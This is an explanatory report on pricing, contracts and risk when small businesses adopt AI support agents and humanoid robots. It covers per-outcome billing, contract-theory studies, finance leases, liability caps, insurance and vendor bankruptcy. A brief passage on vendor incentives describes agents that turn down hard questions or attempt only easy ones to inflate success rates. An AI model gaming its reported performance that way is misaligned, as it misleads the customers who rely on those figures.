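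Zendesk's AI check should catch some of these cases, but Zendesk runs the check and earns money only when a conversation passes. Zendesk does say that customers can see why each conversation got its classification.

A vendor may also count a job as a success when a person still has to finish it. Intercom now bills for "outcomes", not only resolutions, and these include handing a conversation to a worker when the business's instructions tell Fin to do so. If Fin collects an order number and then passes a refund request to the warehouse's staff as instructed, the warehouse pays $0.99 plus the worker's wages for handling the request.

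### How vendors settle disputes

Intercom lets customers look up every conversation they paid for, and cancels a charge if the person returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later month. HubSpot is stricter, and after 72 hours a complaint or a request for a person no longer affects whether it charges. It also charges if the business assigns a worker to the conversation, because only handoffs that the visitor starts prevent a charge.

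In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a Salesforce executive told Martin that Salesforce will provide transcripts so that a customer can check whether it applied its rules correctly. Transcripts don't help a customer who thinks the rules themselves are wrong. If a user closes the chat and goes to a competitor, the executive said, Salesforce can't see why, so it may still charge $2. Salesforce's announcement promises no charge whenever a user asks for a person, but the detailed rules allow a charge if the user's final feedback is positive.

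Even vendors can get their own definitions wrong. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told customers that it wouldn't charge if a member of their staff replied after Fin. A customer raised the issue in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), and Intercom then said that its statement was a mistake and that only the end user's request for more help prevents the charge.

Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, recommends putting the definition of a resolution in the order form, along with billing reports, a dispute process and a remedy if the reported success rate doesn't match the customer's experience. A buyer should also ask for notice of any change in the definition, since a wider definition raises the bill even if the price per resolution stays the same.

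Minimum commitments matter more to small firms. Mansfield reports that Salesforce sells resolutions in prepaid packs of at least 1,000, or $2,000 at list price. A business that gets 300 questions a month, 70% of which the agent resolves, would take almost five months to use one pack. Zendesk includes a small allowance with its subscriptions and, by default, charges for use beyond it. An administrator can turn off the extra charges so that the agent stops when the allowance runs out.

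### The success rate determines who gains

Suppose each attempt to answer a question costs the vendor $0.30, and the vendor charges $0.99 for a success:

> Vendor's break-even success rate = cost per attempt ÷ price per result

The vendor breaks even at a success rate of about 30%. If the buyer could instead pay $0.30 per attempt, it would pay less above that rate and more below it.

| Success rate | Buyer's bill for 1,000 attempts at $0.30 each | Buyer's bill at $0.99 per result | Vendor's profit when paid by result |
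|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 | $99 | −$201 |
| 30% | $300 | $297 | −$3 |
| 50% | $300 | $495 | $195 |
| 80% | $300 | $792 | $492 |

In April 2026, HubSpot changed its price from $1 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. The company reported that 65% of conversations were resolved, so the old price came to $1.54 per resolution. At that rate, the average charge per conversation fell from $1 to about $0.33, so customers got a large price cut and also stopped paying for unresolved conversations.

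Salesforce's pricing allows a direct comparison between paying by result and paying by action. According to Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), a resolution costs as much as 20 standard actions, such as looking up an order. At the list price of 10 cents per action, that is $2 per resolution. Salesforce's agent resolved 70% of inquiries on the company's own help site. At that rate, paying by result costs an average of $1.40 per inquiry, so paying by action is cheaper if inquiries take fewer than 14 standard actions on average, leaving aside any separate charges for data.

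The example warehouse's parcel agent handles 5,000 questions a month and succeeds 80% of the time. A worker would take four minutes, or $2, to answer each question. If every product had the same success rate, the warehouse's monthly costs would be:

| Way of answering | Charge for AI | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers answer everything | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tokens, at 10 cents per attempt | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
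| HubSpot, at $0.50 per result | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Fin, at $0.99 per result | $3,960 | $2,000 | $5,960 |
| Salesforce, at $2 per result | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The warehouse would save nothing at Salesforce's list price, because each resolution costs as much as having a worker answer. The same price could suit a bank or software company whose support staff spend 15 minutes on each problem. The price per result matters more to a low-margin business with short, simple questions than the promise not to charge for failures.

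The token option looks cheapest partly because the table leaves out setup and subscription fees. The warehouse would have to spend $20,000 to connect its own agent. If Fin needed none of that work, the warehouse would save $3,460 a month by paying for tokens and recover the $20,000 in about six months. A business with 500 questions a month would save only $346 a month and need almost five years to recover the setup cost. Per-outcome pricing may therefore suit small businesses even at a high success rate, because the vendor spreads the cost of building the software over many customers.

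### When one side knows more

If a vendor lets every customer choose between paying $0.30 per attempt and $0.99 per result, it may lose money on the customers who choose to pay per result. A business that knows its questions are easy will pay per attempt, while one that knows only 10% of attempts will succeed will pay per result. If only the second kind paid per result, the vendor would have to charge $3 per success to break even, and nobody would accept that price because a worker costs $2.

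More often, the vendor probably knows the likely success rate better than the customer does. It may have handled millions of similar questions, whereas a new customer has no record. If the customer fears a success rate of 30% but the vendor expects 80%, the customer will think $0.99 per result is a fair price compared with $0.30 per attempt. If the vendor is right, the customer will pay $792 for 1,000 attempts that would have cost $300 at the per-attempt price.

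HubSpot says outcome-based pricing works only if agents perform consistently, so a vendor that offers it is probably confident its success rate will be well above break-even. Customers can reduce the vendor's advantage by first testing the agent on their own questions, for example during Intercom's 14-day free trial.

Vendors can also protect themselves by refusing hard cases. At $0.99 per result, a vendor that spends $0.30 per attempt loses money on average on questions with less than a 30% chance of success. But each success saves the warehouse $2 of staff time, so an attempt benefits the two companies together whenever the chance exceeds 15%. The vendor therefore has reason to refuse questions with a 15% to 30% chance of success, even though they would be worth trying.

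If wrong answers do harm, the vendor may instead try to answer too many questions. Suppose each wrong answer costs the warehouse $10. An attempt benefits the two companies together only if it has at least an 86% chance of success, but the vendor profits from any attempt with a chance above 30%. Paying only for results doesn't solve this problem, because the vendor goes unpaid for a harmful answer but doesn't have to cover the damage. The contract would also need a penalty for harmful answers or a list of questions that the agent must pass to a person.

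HubSpot's agent already hands over conversations when its confidence is low. A buyer should track the share of questions the agent refuses as well as the share it resolves, because an agent can raise its success rate by attempting only easy questions.

### How much of the value to give the vendor

A buyer that pays more per result gives the vendor more reason to do good work, but keeps less of the benefit. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out the best compromise for a linear contract, in which the vendor receives a fixed share of the value of the work. In their model, the buyer can measure the quality of the result but can't see which AI model the vendor used or how many tokens it spent.

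Quality rises with each extra token, but by less each time, and approaches a ceiling that depends on the model. The cost parameter, written *τ*, compares the cost of a token with its benefit at the start:

> *τ* = cost of a token ÷ value of the improvement from the first token

At 0.04, the first token costs 4% of the value it adds. The vendor keeps spending tokens until the next one costs as much as the vendor's share of the improvement. If that share is *α*, this gives:

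> Quality, as a share of the ceiling = 1 − *τ* ÷ *α*

> What the buyer keeps = (1 − *α*) × (1 − *τ* ÷ *α*)

The buyer keeps the most when *α* is the square root of *τ*. With a parameter of 0.04, that is 20%.

| Vendor's share | Quality, as a share of the ceiling | Value the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 92% | 46% |
| 100% | 96% | 0% |

Giving the vendor the entire value would raise quality from 80% to 96% but leave the buyer with nothing. Quality would still fall short of the ceiling because the last improvements cost more than they are worth. If the vendor gets 20% of the value, the two parties together gain about 74% of the maximum value after paying for the tokens, compared with 83% if the vendor kept everything. Some of the possible gain is lost because the buyer can't see the vendor's effort.

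The best share for the buyer to offer can be higher when the vendor chooses the model. Suppose a cheaper model has a parameter of 0.01 but can reach only 70% of the better model's ceiling. At a 20% share, the vendor would earn more by using the cheaper model, and quality would be about 67% instead of 80%. The buyer would have to offer about 30% to get the vendor to switch to the better model. Quality would then be 87%, and the buyer would keep 61% of the value, compared with 57% under the best contract for the cheaper model. A small cut in the share from that level could therefore cause a large drop in quality.

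Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with pairs of open-weight models on mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. They measured how accuracy rose with tokens, then simulated a buyer and a vendor that learned by trial and error. Both ended up making choices close to those the theory predicted. This supports the theory's mathematics, but it isn't evidence of how companies behave. The theory also assumes that both sides know the vendor's costs and the value of the work.

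The warehouse saves $2 per answer, of which the vendor receives about half at Fin's price, a quarter at HubSpot's, and all at Salesforce's. A small buyer can't set the price by formula, but it can calculate these shares and use a cheaper competitor's offer to bargain.

### Cheaper checks and customers who leave

A vendor that pays for a good model may still score poorly if the quality test is unreliable, so it will want higher payments to compensate for that risk. Better tests reduce the risk but cost more. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the expensive test only when a cheap one suggests it is worthwhile.

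The warehouse could have software screen all 5,000 of the parcel agent's answers for missing tracking numbers or mentions of refunds, then have a worker check only the suspicious ones. A 30-second check of every answer would cost $1,250 a month. If the software flagged a fifth of them, the cost would fall to $250. The contract would specify how much the vendor earns after each combination of results, so the vendor would know in advance which answers a worker might check.

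In experiments on question answering and computer programming, Saig and colleagues found that adaptive contracts did better than contracts with a fixed level of checking. But the cost of checking can use up the entire benefit. In one of their examples, a good result is worth $2 and costs the vendor $1 to produce. If checking the result costs the buyer another $1, the buyer has nothing left after paying the vendor. This could easily happen with the short, cheap tasks that are common in low-margin businesses.

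Paying per success can also go wrong when customers can leave at any time. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a customer who needs one task done and stops after the first success. The vendor gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that reaches a success at the lowest cost, even if the customer waits through more failures.

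In data from a public leaderboard of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. A vendor paid only for successes would therefore spend about 2.8 times as much, on average, to earn each payment with Opus, so it has no reason to use the better model. A bonus for an unbroken run of successes doesn't solve this if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the vendor then never earns the bonus.

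Velasevic and colleagues instead link payment to a running statistical test of whether the results look more like those of the better model or the cheaper one. They prove that this kind of contract can make the better model more profitable for the vendor, no matter when the customer leaves. The maximum payment must be larger if the better model costs much more or if the two models' results are hard to tell apart.

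This approach needs many results, because distinguishing a success rate of 61% from one of 50% takes about 160 tasks at standard statistical thresholds. The parcel agent handles that many in a day, but an agent that does five programming jobs a month would need more than two and a half years.

### Evidence from aircraft engines

Aircraft engine makers have long offered contracts under which the airline pays for hours flown and the manufacturer covers repairs. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) used a major manufacturer's maintenance records to compare these contracts with traditional ones. Under a traditional contract, the airline paid for labor and parts whenever an engine needed work, so the manufacturer earned money from breakdowns.

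Engines on the second kind of contract were 25% to 40% more reliable, even though an airline that doesn't pay for repairs may take less care of its engines. The results suggested that the manufacturer scheduled maintenance more often and did it more carefully.

Airlines chose their own contracts, and those with newer engines or easier routes might have preferred one kind. The economists therefore used a two-stage statistical model that first estimated how airlines chose a contract, then adjusted the reliability comparison for that choice. The result is more convincing than a simple comparison, but less convincing than a trial that assigned contracts at random.

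The study is the best evidence here that paying by use can improve a physical machine. A robot vendor that handles its own maintenance would have the same incentive. Formic, for example, collects nothing until its robots reach an agreed pace. But flying hours are easy to record and hard to dispute, and an engine maker can do much to prevent breakdowns. A robot's output depends more on the customer, who supplies the stock, arranges the floor and decides when the robot works.

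### Results that are hard to measure or attribute

Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* suggests that outcome-based pricing suits work with clear criteria for success, reliable measurements and a direct comparison with the cost of labor. Packing orders meets all three conditions because both sides can count the boxes, check a sample for mistakes and compare the price with a packer's wages.

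Bain distinguishes an output, such as an updated record, from an outcome, such as a completed business process. A packed box is an output, and if the warehouse pays for each one, it still takes the risk that the box contains the wrong item. If it pays only for correct orders that arrive on time, the vendor takes that risk, but also depends on the warehouse's staff and the delivery company. The vendor would charge extra for delays it can't prevent, so paying for each correctly packed box is probably the better compromise.

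Attribution is harder when the vendor's payment depends on savings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that companies may struggle to tell whether savings came from the AI or from their own efforts. Suppose the warehouse promises a vendor 20% of any reduction in its $3 million wage bill. If a client leaves and the bill falls by 10%, the warehouse owes $60,000 for a saving the vendor didn't cause. Measuring labor costs per order would correct for the lost client, but not for a new manager or better shelving. A fairer comparison would require a similar site without the machine, and most small firms have only one site.

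Care homes face both problems. A family may want a resident to be safe, comfortable and treated with respect, but these results are hard to define in a contract, and they depend on the staff, the resident's health and visits from relatives. Suppose a home has eight falls a month on average and installs a monitoring system that prevents a fifth of them. Even without the system, chance alone would make the monthly count vary from 5 to 11 about four-fifths of the time. The home would need almost four years of records on each side of the installation to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

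Paying for something easier to count can make care worse. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains that strong rewards for one measurable task draw effort away from important tasks that are harder to measure. A vendor paid for each night check has reason to make the checks short and frequent, even if they wake the residents. A vendor paid for preventing falls might prefer homes with healthier residents, or encourage staff to keep people in bed.

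Care homes will therefore probably get per-outcome offers later than warehouses and call centers do, and mainly for work away from residents, such as delivering laundry, cleaning floors or answering questions about bills. For direct care, a home may have to accept a fixed fee and take more of the risk. At the 2.1% margin of American nursing homes, a $100,000 loss would wipe out the profit on about $4.8 million of revenue, so some homes may decide not to try the machine. A short rental with a right to cancel might suit them better than payment by results, because staff and residents could judge the machine without anyone having to measure good care for billing.

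## Who bears the loss when a deployment fails

A business that cancels a robot contract stops paying for the robot, but it doesn't get back what it spent moving shelves or lost by sending orders out late. If the robot hurt someone, the business may have to pay for that too. If the vendor goes bankrupt, a business may lose the use of a robot that still works. The table shows who usually bears each loss before the two sides negotiate.

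| Way of paying | Machine or software | Integration work | Disrupted operations | Harm to third parties | Vendor's collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital purchase | Buyer, less any warranty payment or resale value | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, vendor or both | Buyer keeps the machine but may lose updates and parts |
| Lease from a finance company | Customer, for the whole term | Customer | Customer | Customer, manufacturer or both | Customer still owes the rent |
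| Robots as a service | Vendor, beyond any minimum commitment | Customer, except work the vendor includes | Customer, less any service credits | Customer, vendor or both | Customer loses the robot and usually stops paying |
| Seat subscription | Customer, until the term ends | Customer | Customer | Usually the customer first | Customer loses the service and prepaid fees |
| Per token | Customer, including failed attempts | Customer | Customer | Usually the customer first | Customer loses the service and prepaid credit |
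| Per outcome | Vendor, beyond any minimum commitment | Customer, except work the vendor includes | Customer | Usually the customer first | Customer loses the service and its setup work |

The customer bears the cost of disruption under every pricing model, and this can be the largest loss. Suppose late orders cost the example warehouse a client worth $500,000 a year, or 5% of its sales. If all the costs of serving that client disappeared, the warehouse would lose only $20,000 in profit. If 30% of those costs continued, because the warehouse still had to pay rent and managers, it would lose $164,000, which is more than the first-year bill for a rented Digit.

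Third parties harmed by a failed deployment also tend to bring their claims to the business first, because they dealt with the business, not its software supplier. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about a discounted fare. A business can ask its vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover such claims.

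### One failure, four contracts

Suppose the example warehouse gives up on a Digit in month 12 because the robot never became useful. It has spent $50,000 on integration and lost another $20,000 to late orders and overtime. The table uses Agility's list prices, except in the last row, where a hypothetical vendor charges only for results and the robot produces none.

| Contract | Owed to the vendor | Total with integration and disruption | Share of a year's profit |
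|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | $256,000, less resale value | $326,000 | 82% |
| Rented, 36-month minimum | $331,000 | $401,000 | 100% |
| Rented, cancellable | $127,000 | $197,000 | 49% |
| Paid by outcome | Nothing | $70,000 | 18% |

The two rentals have the same name and monthly fee, but one costs $204,000 more when the robot fails. Buying and renting with a 36-month minimum differ by only $75,000. The cancellation clause therefore shifts more risk than the choice between buying and renting does.

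Agility's $300 million order also runs for three years, but GeekWire reports that it depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. That gives the customer some protection that a small warehouse might not get under a standard contract.

A vendor that refuses free cancellation may accept a notice period or an exit fee. Each month of notice would add $8,500 to the warehouse's loss. The warehouse could pay an exit fee of up to $129,000, about 15 months' rent, and still lose no more than a buyer left with a worthless robot.

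The vendor has good reason to want that fee. Dynamo describes a possible loan to Agility of $120,000 per robot at 12% interest over three years. If a customer returned the robot after a year, Agility would still owe about $85,000 on it.

### When the right to cancel is worth its price

At list prices, renting costs $135,000 more than buying if the robot lasts five years. If the robot fails after one year and has no resale value, a cancellable rental costs $129,000 less. The chance of failure at which the two cost the same on average is:

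> Break-even chance = extra cost if the robot lasts ÷ (extra cost if it lasts + saving if it fails)

This gives $135,000 ÷ $264,000, or about 51%. But the calculation treats a dollar of rent in year five as equal to a dollar paid today. A business that is short of cash should discount later payments, because it could use the money for something else in the meantime.

| Yearly discount rate | Extra cost of renting if the robot lasts five years | Saving if it fails after one year | Break-even chance of failure |
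|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $135,000 | $129,000 | 51% |
| 8% | $76,000 | $132,000 | 37% |
| 15% | $36,000 | $134,000 | 21% |

The last row uses an interest rate of 1.25% a month and assumes the customer pays its bills at the end of each month. If the interest rate is about 23%, the rate implied by Agility's rental price, renting costs no more than buying even if the robot is certain to last.

A resale market would make buying more attractive. If the owner could sell the failed robot for $50,000, the break-even chance of failure would rise from 51% to 63% with no discounting, and from 21% to 28% at a 15% discount rate. A later failure would also favor buying. If the robot failed after two years instead of one, the break-even chance with no discounting would be 68%.

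These thresholds don't apply to the rental with a 36-month minimum. That rental costs more than buying, even at a 15% discount rate, whether the robot fails after one year or lasts five.

Digit has only nine customer sites, too few to estimate the chance of an early failure with much confidence. A buyer who puts that chance between 10% and 40% has no clear answer at a 15% discount rate, and would learn more from a short trial than from a more detailed financial model.

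### Rent that continues when the machine fails

Under a finance lease, the customer picks a machine, and a finance company buys it and rents it to the customer. American states have based their leasing laws on Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-407*, a business customer's promises in a finance lease become "irrevocable and independent" once the customer accepts the goods. The customer must then pay the rent even if the robot doesn't work.

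Many leases repeat this in a "hell or high water" clause. Troutman's *Enforceability of 'Hell or High Water' Clauses in the COVID-19 Business Environment* explains that these clauses require payment even after the equipment is lost or destroyed. Finance companies insist on them because they supply only money and often need to transfer the lease to another funder. Baker Donelson's *Explaining What We Do Finance Leases Versus Vendor Leases* (2011) points out that transferring a lease would be very hard if the customer could withhold rent over a complaint about quality.

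Suppose a finance company bought a Digit for $200,000 and leased it to the example warehouse for five years at $4,055 a month, which works out to 8% interest. If the robot proved useless after a year, the warehouse would still owe 48 payments, or about $195,000.

The warehouse could try to recover its losses from the manufacturer. New Hampshire General Court's *Lessee Under Finance Lease as Beneficiary of Supply Contract* extends the manufacturer's warranties to the customer, and other states have similar rules. But the warehouse would have to keep paying rent while it pursued the claim, and the claim would be worth little if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt.

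A customer can also accept a machine without meaning to. Monitor Daily's *Hell or High Water Clause Comes Under Attack* describes a Kansas farm that leased four irrigation systems for the 2001 corn season but received only three. The first arrived in July, two months late, and didn't match the lease, but the farm used it. The other two arrived in August and September. The farm left them in the fields, never fully assembled, and wrote to reject them in November. A bankruptcy court held the farm liable for all three leases, and an appeals panel agreed, partly because the rejection came too late. The farm argued that it couldn't test the systems until someone had installed them, but the law required only an opportunity to inspect them.

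The same article describes a New York case with the opposite result. The court released a business from its lease on printing equipment that never arrived because the supplier was in bankruptcy, even though the business had signed a certificate accepting the equipment. The lawyer who wrote the article thinks the court was wrong, so another customer might not get the same result.

A robots-as-a-service contract is usually safer for the customer. Dynamo reports that Agility accounts for its rentals as service contracts, treating the customer as the buyer of a working Digit instead of the renter of a particular machine. This accounting is consistent with a contract in which payment depends on service, but it doesn't determine the customer's legal rights.

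That could change when the vendor borrows. The lender may ask the customer to promise not to withhold payment over complaints against the vendor. Whelan (2025), in *Hell or High Water—Maybe*, explains that American law generally lets a lender enforce such a promise, even when the contract isn't a lease. A customer who agrees to pay the lender a set amount each month may still owe that amount after the vendor's bankruptcy has ended the original lease. A small business should therefore have a lawyer read any "consent to assignment" that arrives after it has signed the main contract.

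Owners who personally guarantee a lease can lose their own assets as well as the business. In one case that Whelan describes, a guarantor argued that the vehicles were defective but had to pay because of a waiver of such defenses. In another, a guarantor didn't have to pay because the guarantee covered only specific events, which didn't include missed payments. A restaurant owner who has to give a guarantee should try to limit it in the same way.

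### Acceptance tests, service credits and step-in rights

Because the law may give the customer only a chance to inspect the machine, the contract should delay acceptance until the robot passes a test at the customer's site. The test needs to cover output as well as accuracy. 钛媒体 reports that Digit completed about 98% of its tasks correctly at GXO's warehouse in Georgia, which averaged only 196 totes a day. A robot with those results could pass an accuracy test and still do far too little work to cover its rent.

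After acceptance, the usual remedy for poor service is a service credit, a discount on a later bill. Suppose the contract takes 10% off the month's fee when a robot misses its uptime target. If a Digit breaks down for a week at a one-shift site, the credit is $850, but replacing 40 hours of its work costs $1,200 at $30 an hour. A refund in proportion to the lost hours would be about $2,100.

Some contracts make credits the customer's only remedy. A vendor could then miss its target every month, give up $850 each time, and still hold the customer to the full term. A better clause would let the customer leave without a fee after, say, two missed targets in three months.

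Step-in rights let the customer, or another company it chooses, take over the service if the vendor stops providing it. They are useful only if someone else can do the work. For software, that means keeping the instructions, data and test questions in a form another vendor can use. For a robot, it means access to spare parts, repair manuals and control software, perhaps through an independent company that holds copies until the vendor fails. Dynamo notes that no backup company can service a proprietary humanoid like Digit, so a step-in right would be worth little to its customers today.

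### Liability caps

A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, however large the loss. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Vendors also commonly exclude liability for lost profits. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small restaurant or warehouse usually has to accept the standard ones.

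A cap based on fees gives the least protection to customers who pay the least. The example warehouse pays $500 a month for the tokens its parcel agent uses, so its cap would be $6,000. If each wrong answer cost the warehouse $10, its losses would reach the cap after 600 wrong answers, or about 18 days at 1,000 wrong answers a month.

Per-outcome pricing makes this worse because a vendor that delivers fewer results also collects less, so a cap based on fees would shrink as the agent's performance got worse. With 5,000 questions a month at Fin's price of $0.99, the yearly fees would be about $47,500 at a success rate of 80% but less than $6,000 at 10%. A customer should ask for a cap with a minimum dollar amount, and for a higher cap, or no cap, for injuries and data breaches.

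### Insurance

Ordinary insurance policies cover only some of these losses. Equipment insurance typically pays for a sudden breakdown, but not for a robot that works as designed and is too slow. Liability insurance may cover an injured visitor, but since January 2026 American insurers have had the option of using standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm from generative AI. A business should ask its insurer whether its policy has this exclusion before an AI agent starts dealing with customers.

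A few insurers cover AI performance itself. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has offered a product since 2018 that backs AI vendors' promises about how well their systems work. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool does worse than expected. These products are too new to show how often claims succeed.

Insurance would help a warehouse that could afford the premium but not the full loss. It wouldn't make a doubtful deployment profitable. If a robot has a 20% chance of causing a $256,000 loss, the average loss is $51,200, and the insurer must charge more than that to cover its costs. So few humanoids are at work that an insurer would have to guess the chance of failure, and it would probably charge extra for the uncertainty. It would probably also leave part of the loss with the customer, who might otherwise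 do too little to make the robot succeed.

### Moving the risk to a vendor that might not survive

A warranty or indemnity protects a customer only if the company that gave it can honor it. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) reports that Agility's stock-market filing contained a going-concern warning, in which its auditor, Grant Thornton, expressed "substantial doubt" that the company could stay in business for another year. Agility's managers also said that its cash wouldn't last a year from the date of the financial statements.

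That forecast left out the $465 million Agility has since raised through its merger. According to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, $201 million came from investors led by the manufacturer Foxconn, $164 million from the shell company's trust account, and $100 million from an earlier funding round. The trust had held about $424 million, but 钛媒体 reports that shareholders took back more than 60% of it.

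At the rate Agility used cash in 2025, $465 million would last until about the middle of 2031. *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the new Digit should be generally available later in 2027, after an early access program in the first half of the year. A robot installed at the end of 2027 would turn five at the end of 2032, more than a year after the money ran out. Parts for the roughly 800 robots Agility plans to have working in 2027 would also use up about $120 million of that cash at today's prices.

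The fundraising makes Agility much less likely to collapse in the next year, but it doesn't yet secure five years of service. Agility may earn or raise more money later. The $300 million order offers limited reassurance because it depends on milestones and, according to 智东西, comes from a related party, meaning a customer with existing ties to Agility.

What happens to customers when a robot company closes depends largely on whether the robots need the company's servers:

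- Rethink Robotics, an American maker of factory robots, closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through. Its robots ran their control software on board, and the German company Hahn Group bought its technology and went on selling its Sawyer robot. Owners lost their original supplier but not the use of their machines.
- Embodied, an American company, sold a companion robot for children called Moxie for about $800. In December 2024 it told families that it was closing and that Moxie would stop working without its cloud service. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.
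- Enchanted Tools, which makes the Mirokai robot, has entered liquidation and is seeking a buyer, according to The Robot Report. Customers who rely on its support have to hope that it finds one.

Owning a robot protects a buyer from the vendor's collapse only if the robot can work without the vendor. A buyer could check this during a trial by asking for the robot to be disconnected from the vendor's servers for a day, with safety staff present.

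A vendor is also most likely to collapse when its robots are failing everywhere, which is when customers most need their warranties. A contract that lets the customer withhold payment is safer than one that promises a refund, because a refund depends on the vendor still having money. Paying for support monthly is safer than paying in advance for the same reason. A buyer who paid Agility's $36,000 service fee a year in advance could lose $33,000 of it if the company closed after a month.

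### A checklist for a pilot

A pilot limits the loss only if the customer decides in advance what would end the pilot. The robot column below is for a site with two full shifts, since a Digit can't pay for itself on one shift. The other column is for the example warehouse's parcel agent.

| | Rented robot | Parcel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Cancellable after 12 weeks, with no payment until the robot passes an acceptance test | Pay by the token, with a spending cap |
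| Starting point | Four weeks of records of workers doing the same job | 200 past questions with known answers |
| Size | One robot for 12 weeks, including a busy period | One question in ten for a month, or about 500 |
| Weekly measures | Totes per scheduled hour, staff time spent helping, errors, late orders, near misses | Correct answers, cost per correct answer, harmful answers, repeat questions |
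| Stop at once | Any serious injury, or total spending of $80,000 | Any refund without permission, or spending above the cap |
| Stop at the end | Output below 89% of a worker's, after subtracting staff time spent helping | Fewer than 84% correct, if a wrong answer costs $10 |
| Fallback staffing | Two trained workers available throughout | About 33 hours of staff time in reserve |

The $80,000 limit covers $50,500 in rent and deployment fees and about $29,000 to keep the two workers whose jobs the robot might do. It does not cover the $50,000 of integration work, so the warehouse should test the robot in an area that needs few changes and move the shelves only if the pilot succeeds.

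Measuring a robot's accuracy takes little time, because about 330 totes are enough to distinguish 98% accuracy from 95%. Its breakdown rate takes much longer to measure. Even after 12 weeks without a serious breakdown, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every four weeks. The customer should therefore keep its right to cancel after the pilot ends, at least through the first busy season.

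One manager should have the authority to stop the pilot, preferably someone who didn't choose the robot. Those who chose it may want another month to fix the problems after spending $70,000. The warehouse can allow that if the vendor waives the rent, but the warehouse should set a new date and keep the same targets.

The fallback workers can do other jobs while the robot runs, but they should work a shift at their old job every week or two to stay quick at it. If the pilot succeeds, the warehouse can cut its wage bill by not replacing people who leave. This would save money more slowly than layoffs, but the warehouse would still have people who could do the work if the robot stopped.
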